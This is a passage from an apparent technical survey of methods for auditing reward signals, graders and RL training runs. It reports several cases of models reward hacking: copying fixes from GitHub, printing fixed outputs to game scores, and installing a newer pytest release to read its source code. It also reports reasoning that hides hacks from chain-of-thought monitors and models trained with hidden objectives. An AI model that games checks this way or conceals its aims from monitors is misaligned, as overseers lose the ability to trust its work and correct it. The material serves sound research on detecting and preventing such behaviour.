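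The researchers reversed the labels on a set of pairs, so that the worse answer counted as better, and derived a constitution from 65 of them. With this constitution, GPT-4o reproduced about 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% when it simply chose the better answer. The constitution had therefore captured something real about the labels. But Findeis and colleagues point out that a constitution loses information and is not unique. Even if it includes "prefer the more polite answer", the raters may have cared about something that usually goes along with politeness.

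Revel and colleagues used a fixed list of 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted the reward model to learn. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which it might learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked the features of each text, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score when the others stayed the same. Training on Anthropic's dataset raised the estimate for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the estimate for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The trained model rewarded harmlessness, as intended, but it also still rewarded eloquence. The method can't find spoiler features that are missing from the list.

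*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the features from the data instead. An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but no person can read the result. The researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that has to reconstruct this result from just 32 numbers, of which only about four can be nonzero for a typical pair. This limit pushes each number toward representing one recognizable feature. A positive value means answer A has more of that feature, and a negative value means B does.

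Next, a language model names each feature. It looks at five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model receives only this description and marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs shows more of the feature. If its marks don't correlate with the autoencoder's values, the researchers discard the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

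The last step relates each feature to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z_j* is the value of feature *j*, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The regression estimates β_j, which measures how well the feature predicts the choice between two answers of equal length. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in RL.) The researchers convert β_j into a change in win rate.

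Only the last step uses labels. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are polite, a reward model can't learn to prefer politeness from any number of ratings. A developer can discover this before paying for ratings.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Some of the features with the largest effects were:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
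|---|---|---|
| LMArena, public votes on chatbot answers | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

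The refusals that lost on LMArena were often correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer was often unsafe. A developer who combines this dataset with Anthropic's therefore trains the reward model on opposite labels for the same behavior.

Movva and colleagues tested how much the LMArena labels mattered by reversing the 1,000 in which this feature was strongest and training a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the model's other abilities did not measurably change. The model was still wrong on more than half of the test, but the experiment confirms that the method had found labels that substantially reduced safety accuracy.

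The sustainability result is easier to misread. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political center or left, so they probably didn't object to sustainability itself. The examples suggest that they disliked seeing it brought up in answers to unrelated questions. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize environmental topics even where they are relevant. The regression can't distinguish a dislike of the topic from a dislike of irrelevant mentions, because it identifies which features correlate with raters' choices, not why raters made them.

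The features capture much of what a reward model can learn, but not all of it. When predicting choices, they improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a reward model trained on the same data. In one dataset, a model judge matched 60% of raters' written explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method on each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But when they put both sets of features into one regression on the Peking University safety data, eight of the Inverse Constitutional AI features were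 significant and only four of their own. They consider the methods complementary because theirs tends to find specific patterns and Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broad principles.

The method would be unlikely to reveal that raters prefer confident mistakes, because embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is right. For this reason, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Rare habits are also hard to find with 32 features. The features the researchers highlight occur in 4% to 45% of pairs, and a word that appears in one answer in a thousand would probably not get its own feature.

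*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains that the reason for a choice is hard to recover because two options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model cannot identify which difference mattered. The researchers ask a language model why someone might choose each option, condense its reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, and fit the preference model to those.

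In a test of this approach, about 900 people chose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. Using the dimensions improved predictions of people's later choices, and letting people correct the model's conclusions about their preferences could improve those predictions further. Developers could use such corrections to collect raters' reasons, which ordinary preference pairs leave out.

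The method's dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14–17% for films, wines and moral dilemmas. The method also relies on a language model's judgment of which reasons are plausible. This helps when people choose for ordinary reasons, but it makes the method poorly suited to finding an unusual reward, such as one that favors goblins.

### Comparing the rewards of paired outputs

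Developers who already suspect a feature can test the reward for it directly. They take pairs of outputs for the same task that differ only in that feature, score both, and average the gaps:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(y_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

The test works with any grader that gives a score. Because the tester deliberately changes the feature, a consistent gap between the scores is evidence that the feature itself raises the reward. OpenAI's comparison in the goblin case lacked this control. A stricter test would be to replace "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answer and score it again.

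A gap of only 0.11 points can be enough to triple the odds of a habit. If the gaps vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one point, a developer needs about 650 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.11 points at the 5% significance level. With only 50 pairs, the standard error would be 0.14 points, which is larger than the gap itself, so a result of "no significant difference" would not rule out a gap of that size.

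Revel and colleagues ran a version of this test on a random 1% of Anthropic's dataset. They had a small language model change the tone of the answers while keeping the meaning, and used a separate model to check that the two versions were similar. They analyzed only cases where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs in the full dataset and 71% of the rewritten ones. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a significant effect. When the rewrite made the preferred answer less positive or the rejected answer more positive, the odds that the reward model would stop agreeing with the human rose by 12–13%. This effect is modest, but tone should have had no effect if the meaning was the same.

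It is hard to change only one thing in a text. If the flattering version of an answer opens with a 12-word compliment, it is also 12 words longer, and a reward model that adds 0.01 points per word will score it 0.12 points higher for length alone. Adding a neutral 12-word opening to the other version removes this confound. A model that rewrites answers also leaves traces of its own style, which may raise or lower the reward, so the same model should write both versions.

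An average can hide reward gaps in opposite directions. A reward that favors jokes in casual chat and penalizes them in medical advice might show no gap overall. The test conditions also have to match training, so a comparison made without the Nerdy prompt would have missed OpenAI's faulty reward. If a consistent gap appears, someone still has to decide whether the developers wanted it, because a good reward model should also consistently score right answers above wrong ones.

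The biggest limitation is that developers have to suspect the right feature. They can get candidates from user complaints or from a method like Movva and colleagues', but testing many candidates produces false alarms. Of 100 features with no effect, about five will look significant at the 5% level. Movva and colleagues and Revel and colleagues both use a stricter threshold for this reason, which makes weak effects harder to detect.

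### Attacking an environment before training

An environment's grader can also accept attempts that don't complete the task. To check for this, auditors ask a capable model to earn the reward without doing the task, and collect the attempts that the grader accepts.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,968 command-line agent tasks for weaknesses in their graders. Three commercial models received the task descriptions but not the graders' code. They passed 4,848 times, and a model judge classified 75% of those passes as hacks. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. Many worked by imitating the evidence the grader checked for, and a single task often had several independent weaknesses. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with confirmed hacks by hand and found no false positives.

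Rajan relied less on a judge's opinion. For each of 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model received the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the correct fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the fix.

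| Attacking model | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, correct fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still be valid. The last row is closest to RL, where the policy doesn't see the answer. A stronger attacker more than doubled the rate on the same tests, so an audit result means little unless the auditors report which attacker they used. The tasks come from only two software projects, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of coding environments.

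The comparison with the correct fix was necessary because counting every passing attack would have made sound tests look broken. When Rajan hid the fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the passing patches it offered as exploits were the correct fix.

New tests written to block exploits also need checking. Rajan had a model write such tests, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Adding them would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections. A model judge then assessed whether each new test blocked its exploit. Of its "yes" verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the code, and only 31 of those were correct. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. A later version of the procedure kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced working tests for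 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's training data.

Zhong and colleagues made the check on honest solutions part of the repair process. In their *hacker-fixer loop*, one model attacks the grader, a second changes the grader to block the attack, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The change stays only if the honest attempt passes. The loop stops after ten rounds, or once the attacker fails three times in a row. The attacker can read the grader's code, which the policy will not see, so a fairly weak model can find weaknesses that a stronger one might otherwise discover during training. Fixes to shared code go into a common repository, so a repair made for one task protects others.

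The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to attack and repair the graders, then tested the repaired graders against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 command-line tasks, it fell from 39% to 17%. KernelBench is the easier case because its tasks share a single grader and the researchers measured success on only one task. The repairs to the command-line tasks were less effective against exploits that other teams had already published, lowering the success rate from 50% to 39%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) adds a judge to the loop to separate real hacks from honest solutions before any repair. According to Rajan, this version cut Claude Opus 5's success rate on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

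Testing a grader on only one honest solution does little to show whether it is too strict. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs against a single reference solution to save computing time. The check missed that the fixer had blocked a legitimate way of loading code, because the reference solution didn't load code that way. Testing on a model's varied solutions is more likely to expose such a mistake.

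Attackers look for shortcuts, so they can miss a grader that is too lenient. To test graders for scientific tasks, Rajan damaged correct outputs in known ways, such as by adding noise or changing their scale, and submitted them for grading. Five of 40 graders accepted wrong results. An attacking agent had spent up to an hour on each of 61 tasks from the same benchmark, including the tasks for four of these five graders, and passed none of them.

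An audit can find weaknesses in a grader, but models may not exploit them. Rajan found exploits for nine of the 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but could confirm only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 passing ones from five leading models. That count is a lower bound, and RL could make a rare exploit common. Still, the result suggests that developers should first fix the weaknesses that already let wrong solutions from their own starting model pass.

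Finally, an environment can be broken before the model does anything. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used AI agents to set up 200 software applications for training. The agents often left placeholder data in the software or stopped at the wrong screen, and their reports of what they had checked were unreliable. A separate agent therefore compared screenshots, logs and data with a checklist. This catches faulty setups but not weak graders. The checking agent may also miss some of the setup agents' mistakes because it ran on the same family of models.

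### Keeping track of versions

A check applies only to the version checked. Rajan discovered this during the repair experiment, in which a script looked up each exploit by its position in a results file that a later run had overwritten. In three of the four runs, the model therefore wrote its new tests against 20 exploits, 19 of which differed from the ones Rajan had verified. No error message appeared. Storing a *hash*, a short value computed from a file's contents, would have revealed the change.

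Developers can store similar information with everything that carries a label:

| Item | What to store with it | What a developer can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Version of the instructions, rater, date | Whether choices changed when the instructions or the raters did |
| Reward score | Version of the reward model or rubric | Which scores came from a grader that proved faulty |
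| SFT example | Model, system prompt and reward that produced it | Which examples to remove along with a bad reward |
| Environment | Setup scripts, tests and reference solution | Whether a higher pass rate came from a better model or easier tests |

With such records, a developer who discovers that a reward favors goblins could find every SFT example that the reward helped select, including those with subtler signs of the same style. Without them, the developer has to search the examples for words like "goblin", which can miss the subtler cases.

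The records should include the items themselves. Rajan also audited 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments, and found attacks that passed on four of them. On two of those four, the attacks may have been correct solutions, but the run saved only excerpts of the code, so nobody can run it to check. The format also matters, because developers often save an environment as a snapshot of a whole machine, which they can restore but can't easily inspect. Aggarwal and colleagues instead define their environments through setup scripts, which developers can compare line by line between versions.

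Version numbers don't capture every change. Raters' standards can drift while their instructions stay the same, and a company can update a model judge while keeping the judge's name, as Jigsaw did with its toxicity classifier. To detect either change, developers can mix some old items into each new batch and compare those items' new labels with their original ones.

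## Checking what a model learned during and after training

An environment that auditors could not exploit before training can still fail during training, because the policy makes far more attempts than any auditor and training reinforces whatever earns reward. Developers therefore keep inspecting rollouts while the model trains. After training, they can compare saved versions of the model to work out what it learned from the reward, or read the reasoning it writes before its answers.

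### Auditing rollouts

At the company General Reasoning, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments. Every one to three days the researchers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, extracting the tool results, rewards and errors from each one and running four kinds of check:

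| Check | What the auditors looked for |
|---|---|
| Invariants | Events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session or an infinite reward |
| Health | The share of sessions lost to crashes and other faults in the environment |
| Signatures | Known signs of cheating, such as commands that read the grader's files or download code from outside |
| Scores | Many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment |

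For the best sessions, they rebuilt the submitted work from the agents' edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

A search for signatures finds only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought to describe, but unusual scores can reveal others. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74 points. A program could earn that score, 75% of the best honest result, by printing "error" for every input. In another, agents had to write a database server in the language Rust, and one team submitted a Rust program that only started a Python server.

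Some scoring formulas also rewarded guessing. One environment asked for programs that accept valid cryptographic inputs and reject invalid ones. If a program accepts a share *a* of the valid inputs and rejects a share *b* of the invalid ones, its score was proportional to *a* × *b*. A program that rejects everything gets zero, but one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of the marks. The researchers calculated that a coin-flipper would have scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as an honest but incomplete program. They replaced most formulas of this kind with ones that correct for chance, such as

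$$J = a + b - 1$$

With this formula, the coin-flipper and the program that rejects everything both get zero. The formula is the same *J* used to measure how reliable a grader is, applied here to the program being graded.

Over the run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to 114 environments. In 60 of them, the model had been receiving some form of the reference answer, usually through feedback messages. When the researchers closed one route, the model often exploited another. For example, after they removed later versions of the code from one set of bug-fixing tasks, the model downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

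The audits also found wrong rewards unrelated to cheating. An environment with a technical fault could return a score of zero, which the training algorithm treated as the model's failure. Zarov and colleagues point out that such zeros correlate with the model's behavior, so an infrastructure fault can act as a misspecified label. If ambitious programs run out of memory more often than modest ones, for example, the policy learns to write modest programs.

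Xiaomi's developers combined audits with a correction to the reward when they trained the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Before training, they had an agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required and judged the attempts itself. Tasks were marked for review if its judgments disagreed with the tests. A third agent searched the environments for exploits, and the developers kept repairing them until it could find no more.

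They continued to audit rollouts during training, because a changing policy can discover shortcuts that the attacker missed. For some of the coding tasks, a model grader also compared all the attempts at a task as they came in. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. In one example of such cheating, an agent assigned to fix a bug in pytest, a software testing tool, installed a newer release to look at its source code.

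Setting a copied answer's reward to zero penalizes it as well as withholding credit. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts at a task pass, and two of those eight copied the answer. Measured against the group's average reward of 0.5, a copied answer gets +0.5, the same as an honest one. If the two copied answers' rewards are set to zero, the average falls to 0.375. The honest passes then get +0.625 and the copied answers get −0.375, so training makes copying less likely.

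Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. This self-reported figure leaves out any hacking that the grader missed. If 2% of attempts are confirmed hacks and the grader catches 80% of hacks, the real share is 2.5%. If it catches only 20%, the real share is 10%. Training can also lower the grader's catch rate, because the hacks it catches lose their reward while the ones it misses keep theirs. A low, steady count could therefore mean either that the policy stopped hacking or that it moved to hacks the grader doesn't detect.

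### Inferring the objective from changes in behavior

Rollout audits look for attempts that are wrong in themselves, so they can miss a gradual change in style or attitude. To find such changes, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, compare a model's *checkpoints*, the versions that developers save as training goes on. While the descriptions of preference data covered earlier start from raters' choices, this method starts from what the model did in response to the reward. It assumes that the reward is roughly a weighted sum of a few objectives that people can state in words:

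$$r(x,y) \approx w_1 s_1(x,y) + w_2 s_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k s_k(x,y)$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* a response. Each *s* is a model judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the response meets one objective, and each *w* is that objective's weight. A program called Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It draws 100 prompts and collects responses to them from every checkpoint. It uses the current list of objectives to predict the rewards, then keeps the 25 prompts with the worst predictions.
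2. A language model reads the responses to three of these prompts at a time, in the order of training, and proposes two objectives that could explain how the responses changed.
3. The program picks the proposal that most improves the predictions.
4. It adds this objective to the list if the objective passes two tests. Other model judges have to give similar scores when they work from its description, and its average score has to follow a simple trend across the checkpoints, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off.

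Working from the worst predictions keeps the program from repeatedly proposing the same obvious objective. Suppose a reward strongly favors detail and weakly favors flattery. Once "more detail" is on the list, the largest remaining errors will tend to come from prompts where flattery affected the reward, so the language model's input will include more examples of flattery.

To test a finished list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on it and scored that model with the original reward. In the main experiments, the new model consistently earned, on average, more than 90% as much reward as a model trained on the original reward. Some of the original rewards were known mixtures of three objectives, and others came from open reward models.

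This percentage can make a list look more complete than it is, because it includes reward the model would have earned without any training. Suppose the starting model averages 0.70, a model trained on the original reward averages 0.80, and a model trained on the list averages 0.74. The percentage is 92.5%, although training on the list reproduced only 40% of the improvement.

The result was more modest when human judges compared responses. Participants saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others, so guessing would pick each one 25% of the time. They chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a model trained on a list that a language model had written in a single attempt, and 20.6% for the untrained model.

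The test closest to a real audit used a reward model for helpfulness on prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset. Obj-Disco's list included a misaligned objective, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", in 20 of 34 runs (59%). Lists written in one go never included one. Lists chosen from 15 objectives prepared in advance did in 44% of runs, and the difference from Obj-Disco was not statistically significant.

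Obj-Disco missed the problem in 14 runs, so a single list with no misaligned objective is weak evidence that a reward is sound. If runs were independent, at least one of three would find the problem about 93% of the time. Chen and colleagues also replaced the misaligned objective in one of the lists with its opposite and retrained the model. Ten further runs then found nothing misaligned. At the earlier detection rate, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 7,000, so the repair probably worked.

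The method can also distinguish behaviors that share a label. Chen and colleagues trained policies on the same prompts with different reward models, including a larger and a smaller one from the same family. Both encouraged caution about sensitive requests, but the policy trained with the larger one tended to refuse harmful requests, while the policy trained with the smaller one tended to hedge and add disclaimers. A developer who saw only that both policies had good harmlessness scores would miss this difference.

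Obj-Disco needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. It also relies heavily on model judges. When people scored responses using the same descriptions as the judges, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.5. Different runs produce different lists, and a sample of 100 prompts is likely to miss rare habits.

### Finding the stage that changed a behavior

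To repair a label, developers also need to know which stage of training introduced the behavior. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions expressed by small Llama and Qwen models during SFT and then during training on preference pairs. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

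The *drift magnitude* is how much the average probability of a stance changes over a stage. The *drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before this probability nears its highest or lowest value.

During SFT, the opinions changed early, and the changes depended on the dataset. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability was near its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but increased support for immigration by 0.15.

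The datasets had leanings similar to those of the models trained on them. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so each model picked up a stance from labels meant for something else.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two popular datasets then changed these opinions little or not at all. They suggest that the two answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ mostly in style. But on climate change, one preference method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than the 0.15 shift on immigration that they count as an effect of SFT. A safer conclusion is that SFT made the larger and faster changes in most of their comparisons.

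They then wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. The same labels can have very different effects depending on the training method. When the labels favored support for immigration, direct preference optimization raised a Llama model's support by 0.53, while SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the policy with a starting model, raised it by 0.15. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model left support unchanged, though a weaker penalty allowed more change, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts.

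If a model becomes neutral during SFT, developers should look for the cause in the SFT examples, even if they first notice the neutrality after RL. But the timing doesn't show which examples are responsible. The method also tests only the topics its questions cover, so it would have shown nothing about goblins unless someone had asked about them.

### Reasoning that doesn't mention the reward

Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can use a second model, called a *monitor*, to read this reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tests whether a monitor can catch reward hacking that a model has learned from a misspecified reward.

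They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts. One copy received a true reward that matched the stated task, and the other received a misspecified one:

| Stated task | True reward favors | Misspecified reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Answers within the limit | Answers over the limit |
| Judge two responses fairly, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model | Equal scores for both | A score of 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude |
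| Write code that passes all the tests | Code that passes all ten tests | Code that passes some tests and fails others |

For the judging task, Yan and Hewitt used only pairs that people had rated as equally good. The models were two open models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They trained each model on every task from three random starting points.

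The copies trained with the true reward hacked in 5% of their outputs on average, compared with 87% for those trained with the misspecified reward. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the task and the model's reasoning but not its final output. It flagged only about 18% of the hacks.

The monitor missed so many because the models reasoned mostly about what the prompt asked for. In the first task, they reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The reward depended only on the final output, so a model could earn it without stating in its reasoning what was being rewarded.

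A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained some evidence of a hack. GPT-5.6 Luna was better than the older GPT-4.1 mini at detecting a long list of topics that would break the word limit, or a faulty draft of a program, but it caught no more hacks on the judging task.

These tasks are unusual because the reward contradicts an explicit instruction, so Yan and Hewitt repeated the first task without mentioning a word limit in the prompt. For two of the three models, the reasoning became even harder to monitor. The larger OpenAI model became easier to monitor because it listed many topics to cover, which revealed that a long answer was coming. A model can therefore learn a hidden hack even when the reward doesn't contradict anything in the prompt.

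The monitor's failure is also a reference failure, because the monitor treats the reasoning as a label for the objective the model pursues, and these models had learned to write about one objective while acting on another.

### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, *reward description training*, teaches a model to mention what the reward favors. Nobody has to know beforehand whether the reward is wrong, or how:

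1. Train the model once with the reward as it is. Every ten steps, collect several responses to each of 50 separate prompts and store them with their rewards.
2. Pick the five prompts whose responses varied most in reward. Give these responses and rewards to a language model, along with the stated task and a warning that the reward may not match it. Ask for eight descriptions of what the reward favors.
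3. Add each description to the prompts of the original, untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Restart training from the original model with the same reward. For each prompt, include the description in half of the attempts.
5. Update the model as if the description had never been in the prompt, so that it learns to produce the same reasoning from an ordinary prompt.

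The third step works as a test because an accurate account of what earns reward should help a model earn it. The fourth step includes the description only half the time because the algorithm needs to compare reasoning that mentions the description with reasoning that doesn't. In early trials with the description in every prompt, nearly all of the reasoning mentioned it, whether the response earned a high or low reward, so training did not reinforce mentioning it.

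After this training, the monitor flagged about 85% of the hacks. The reasoning had become much more open, and in the coding task it included lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

A monitor could reach 100% by flagging everything, so Yan and Hewitt also report scores that count false alarms. One score multiplies the share of the wrongly trained copy's outputs that the monitor flags by the share of the correctly trained copy's outputs that it clears. For example, flagging 80% and clearing 75% gives 0.60. This score rose on average from 0.17 to 0.59. A second score, which also penalizes the monitor for flagging the wrongly trained copy when that copy doesn't hack, rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

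The researchers also gave the models' reasoning to the original model, which had never learned to hack, and had it write the final output. In the coding task, it hacked 28 percentage points more often with the more open reasoning than with the reasoning from ordinary training. In the word-limit task, it hacked about equally often with both kinds. A plan to cover a long list of topics leads to an overlong answer just as reliably as a stated intention to break the limit. Reasoning can therefore cause a hack even when it contains little that a monitor would recognize.

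The method requires a second complete RL run, and it doesn't repair the reward. Models still hacked in 79% of outputs, down from 87%, and most of that drop came from a single model that learned the word-limit hack less well in the second run. Developers can catch a policy that openly plans to write faulty code, but the method doesn't stop the policy from writing it.

It also makes the monitor more likely to flag correctly trained models, most of all in the judging task, where the true reward was described as favoring scores as close as possible to a tie, whatever the quality of the responses. That description was accurate. People had rated both responses in every pair as equally good, so a model could earn the full reward by always answering 50–50 without reading either one. This could easily lead to goal misgeneralization, because the same policy would fail on any pair of unequal quality.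 Yan and Hewitt count the resulting flags as false alarms, but some suspicion was arguably warranted.

Other descriptions were wrong. For one coding model trained with the true reward, the grader ran ten tests, but according to the description, it judged solutions by how familiar they looked and might reject valid but unusual ones.

A developer may not need the second run. By the end of the third step, the developer has a sentence such as "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". If a few more comparisons confirm that sentence, repairing the reward is better than training a model to report that it follows the flawed reward. The second run makes more sense when nobody can repair the reward, or when developers expect some errors to remain.

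The experiments don't show how well the method would handle a subtle error, because each misspecified reward followed one simple rule that affected every output. A reward model that adds 0.3 points for flattery, on top of many legitimate preferences, would leave a much fainter pattern in the responses to five prompts. Training a model to state what earns reward and then do it could also encourage the focus on graders that Anthropic found in Hacker-Opus. Yan and Hewitt measured behavior only on the three tasks they trained on, so their results don't rule this out.

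### Blind audits

Yan and Hewitt could count the monitor's misses because they had chosen the faulty rewards themselves. A *blind audit* tests human auditors in a similar way. One group gives a model a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. According to Chen and colleagues, Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model, then asked separate teams to discover it with prompting tools and with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

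A blind audit has an advantage over an ordinary one because the organizers already know what is wrong with the model. If the auditors find nothing, the organizers know the audit failed and can look for the cause. Nobody can tell whether an audit of a commercial model that finds nothing has missed a problem.

Chen and colleagues object that such a study looks for a single objective the organizers already know, while developers often can't anticipate the range of behaviors training may produce. Auditors may also search harder when they know something is hidden. Few teams can take part, so the results are imprecise. Even if all five of five teams succeeded, a 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 48% to 100%.

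Developers could use the same idea to check their rollout audits. If they mixed 100 known hacks into a batch of rollouts and the audit caught 60, they could estimate that a confirmed hacking share of 2% meant a real share of about 3.3%. This estimate would be too low if the policy's own hacks were harder to recognize than the planted ones, which is likely once training no longer rewards obvious hacks.

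Several of these methods depend on records that developers can collect only while training is under way, so they have to plan for them in advance:

| Method | What developers need | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout audit | Full logs of attempts and rewards, known signs of cheating, and time to examine the best-scoring attempts | Specific hacks and faulty environments |
| Setting confirmed hacks to zero | A grader that can inspect attempts during training | How much recognized hacking occurs, while discouraging it |
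| Inferring objectives with Obj-Disco | Checkpoints, reward scores and model judges | Broad behaviors that the reward encourages, including ones nobody had listed |
| Comparing stances across checkpoints | Checkpoints from each stage and a fixed set of questions | The stage at which a chosen behavior changed |
| Changing one suspected cue, such as moving a visible mark | A specific suspicion and control over the prompt | Whether the model relies on that cue |
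| Monitoring the reasoning | Access to the chain of thought | Hacks that the reasoning reveals |
| Reward description training | Stored rollouts with rewards, and a second RL run | What the reward seems to favor, and more of the hacks it causes |
| Blind audit | A model with a planted objective, and auditors who don't know what it is | Whether auditors and their tools can find an objective of that kind |
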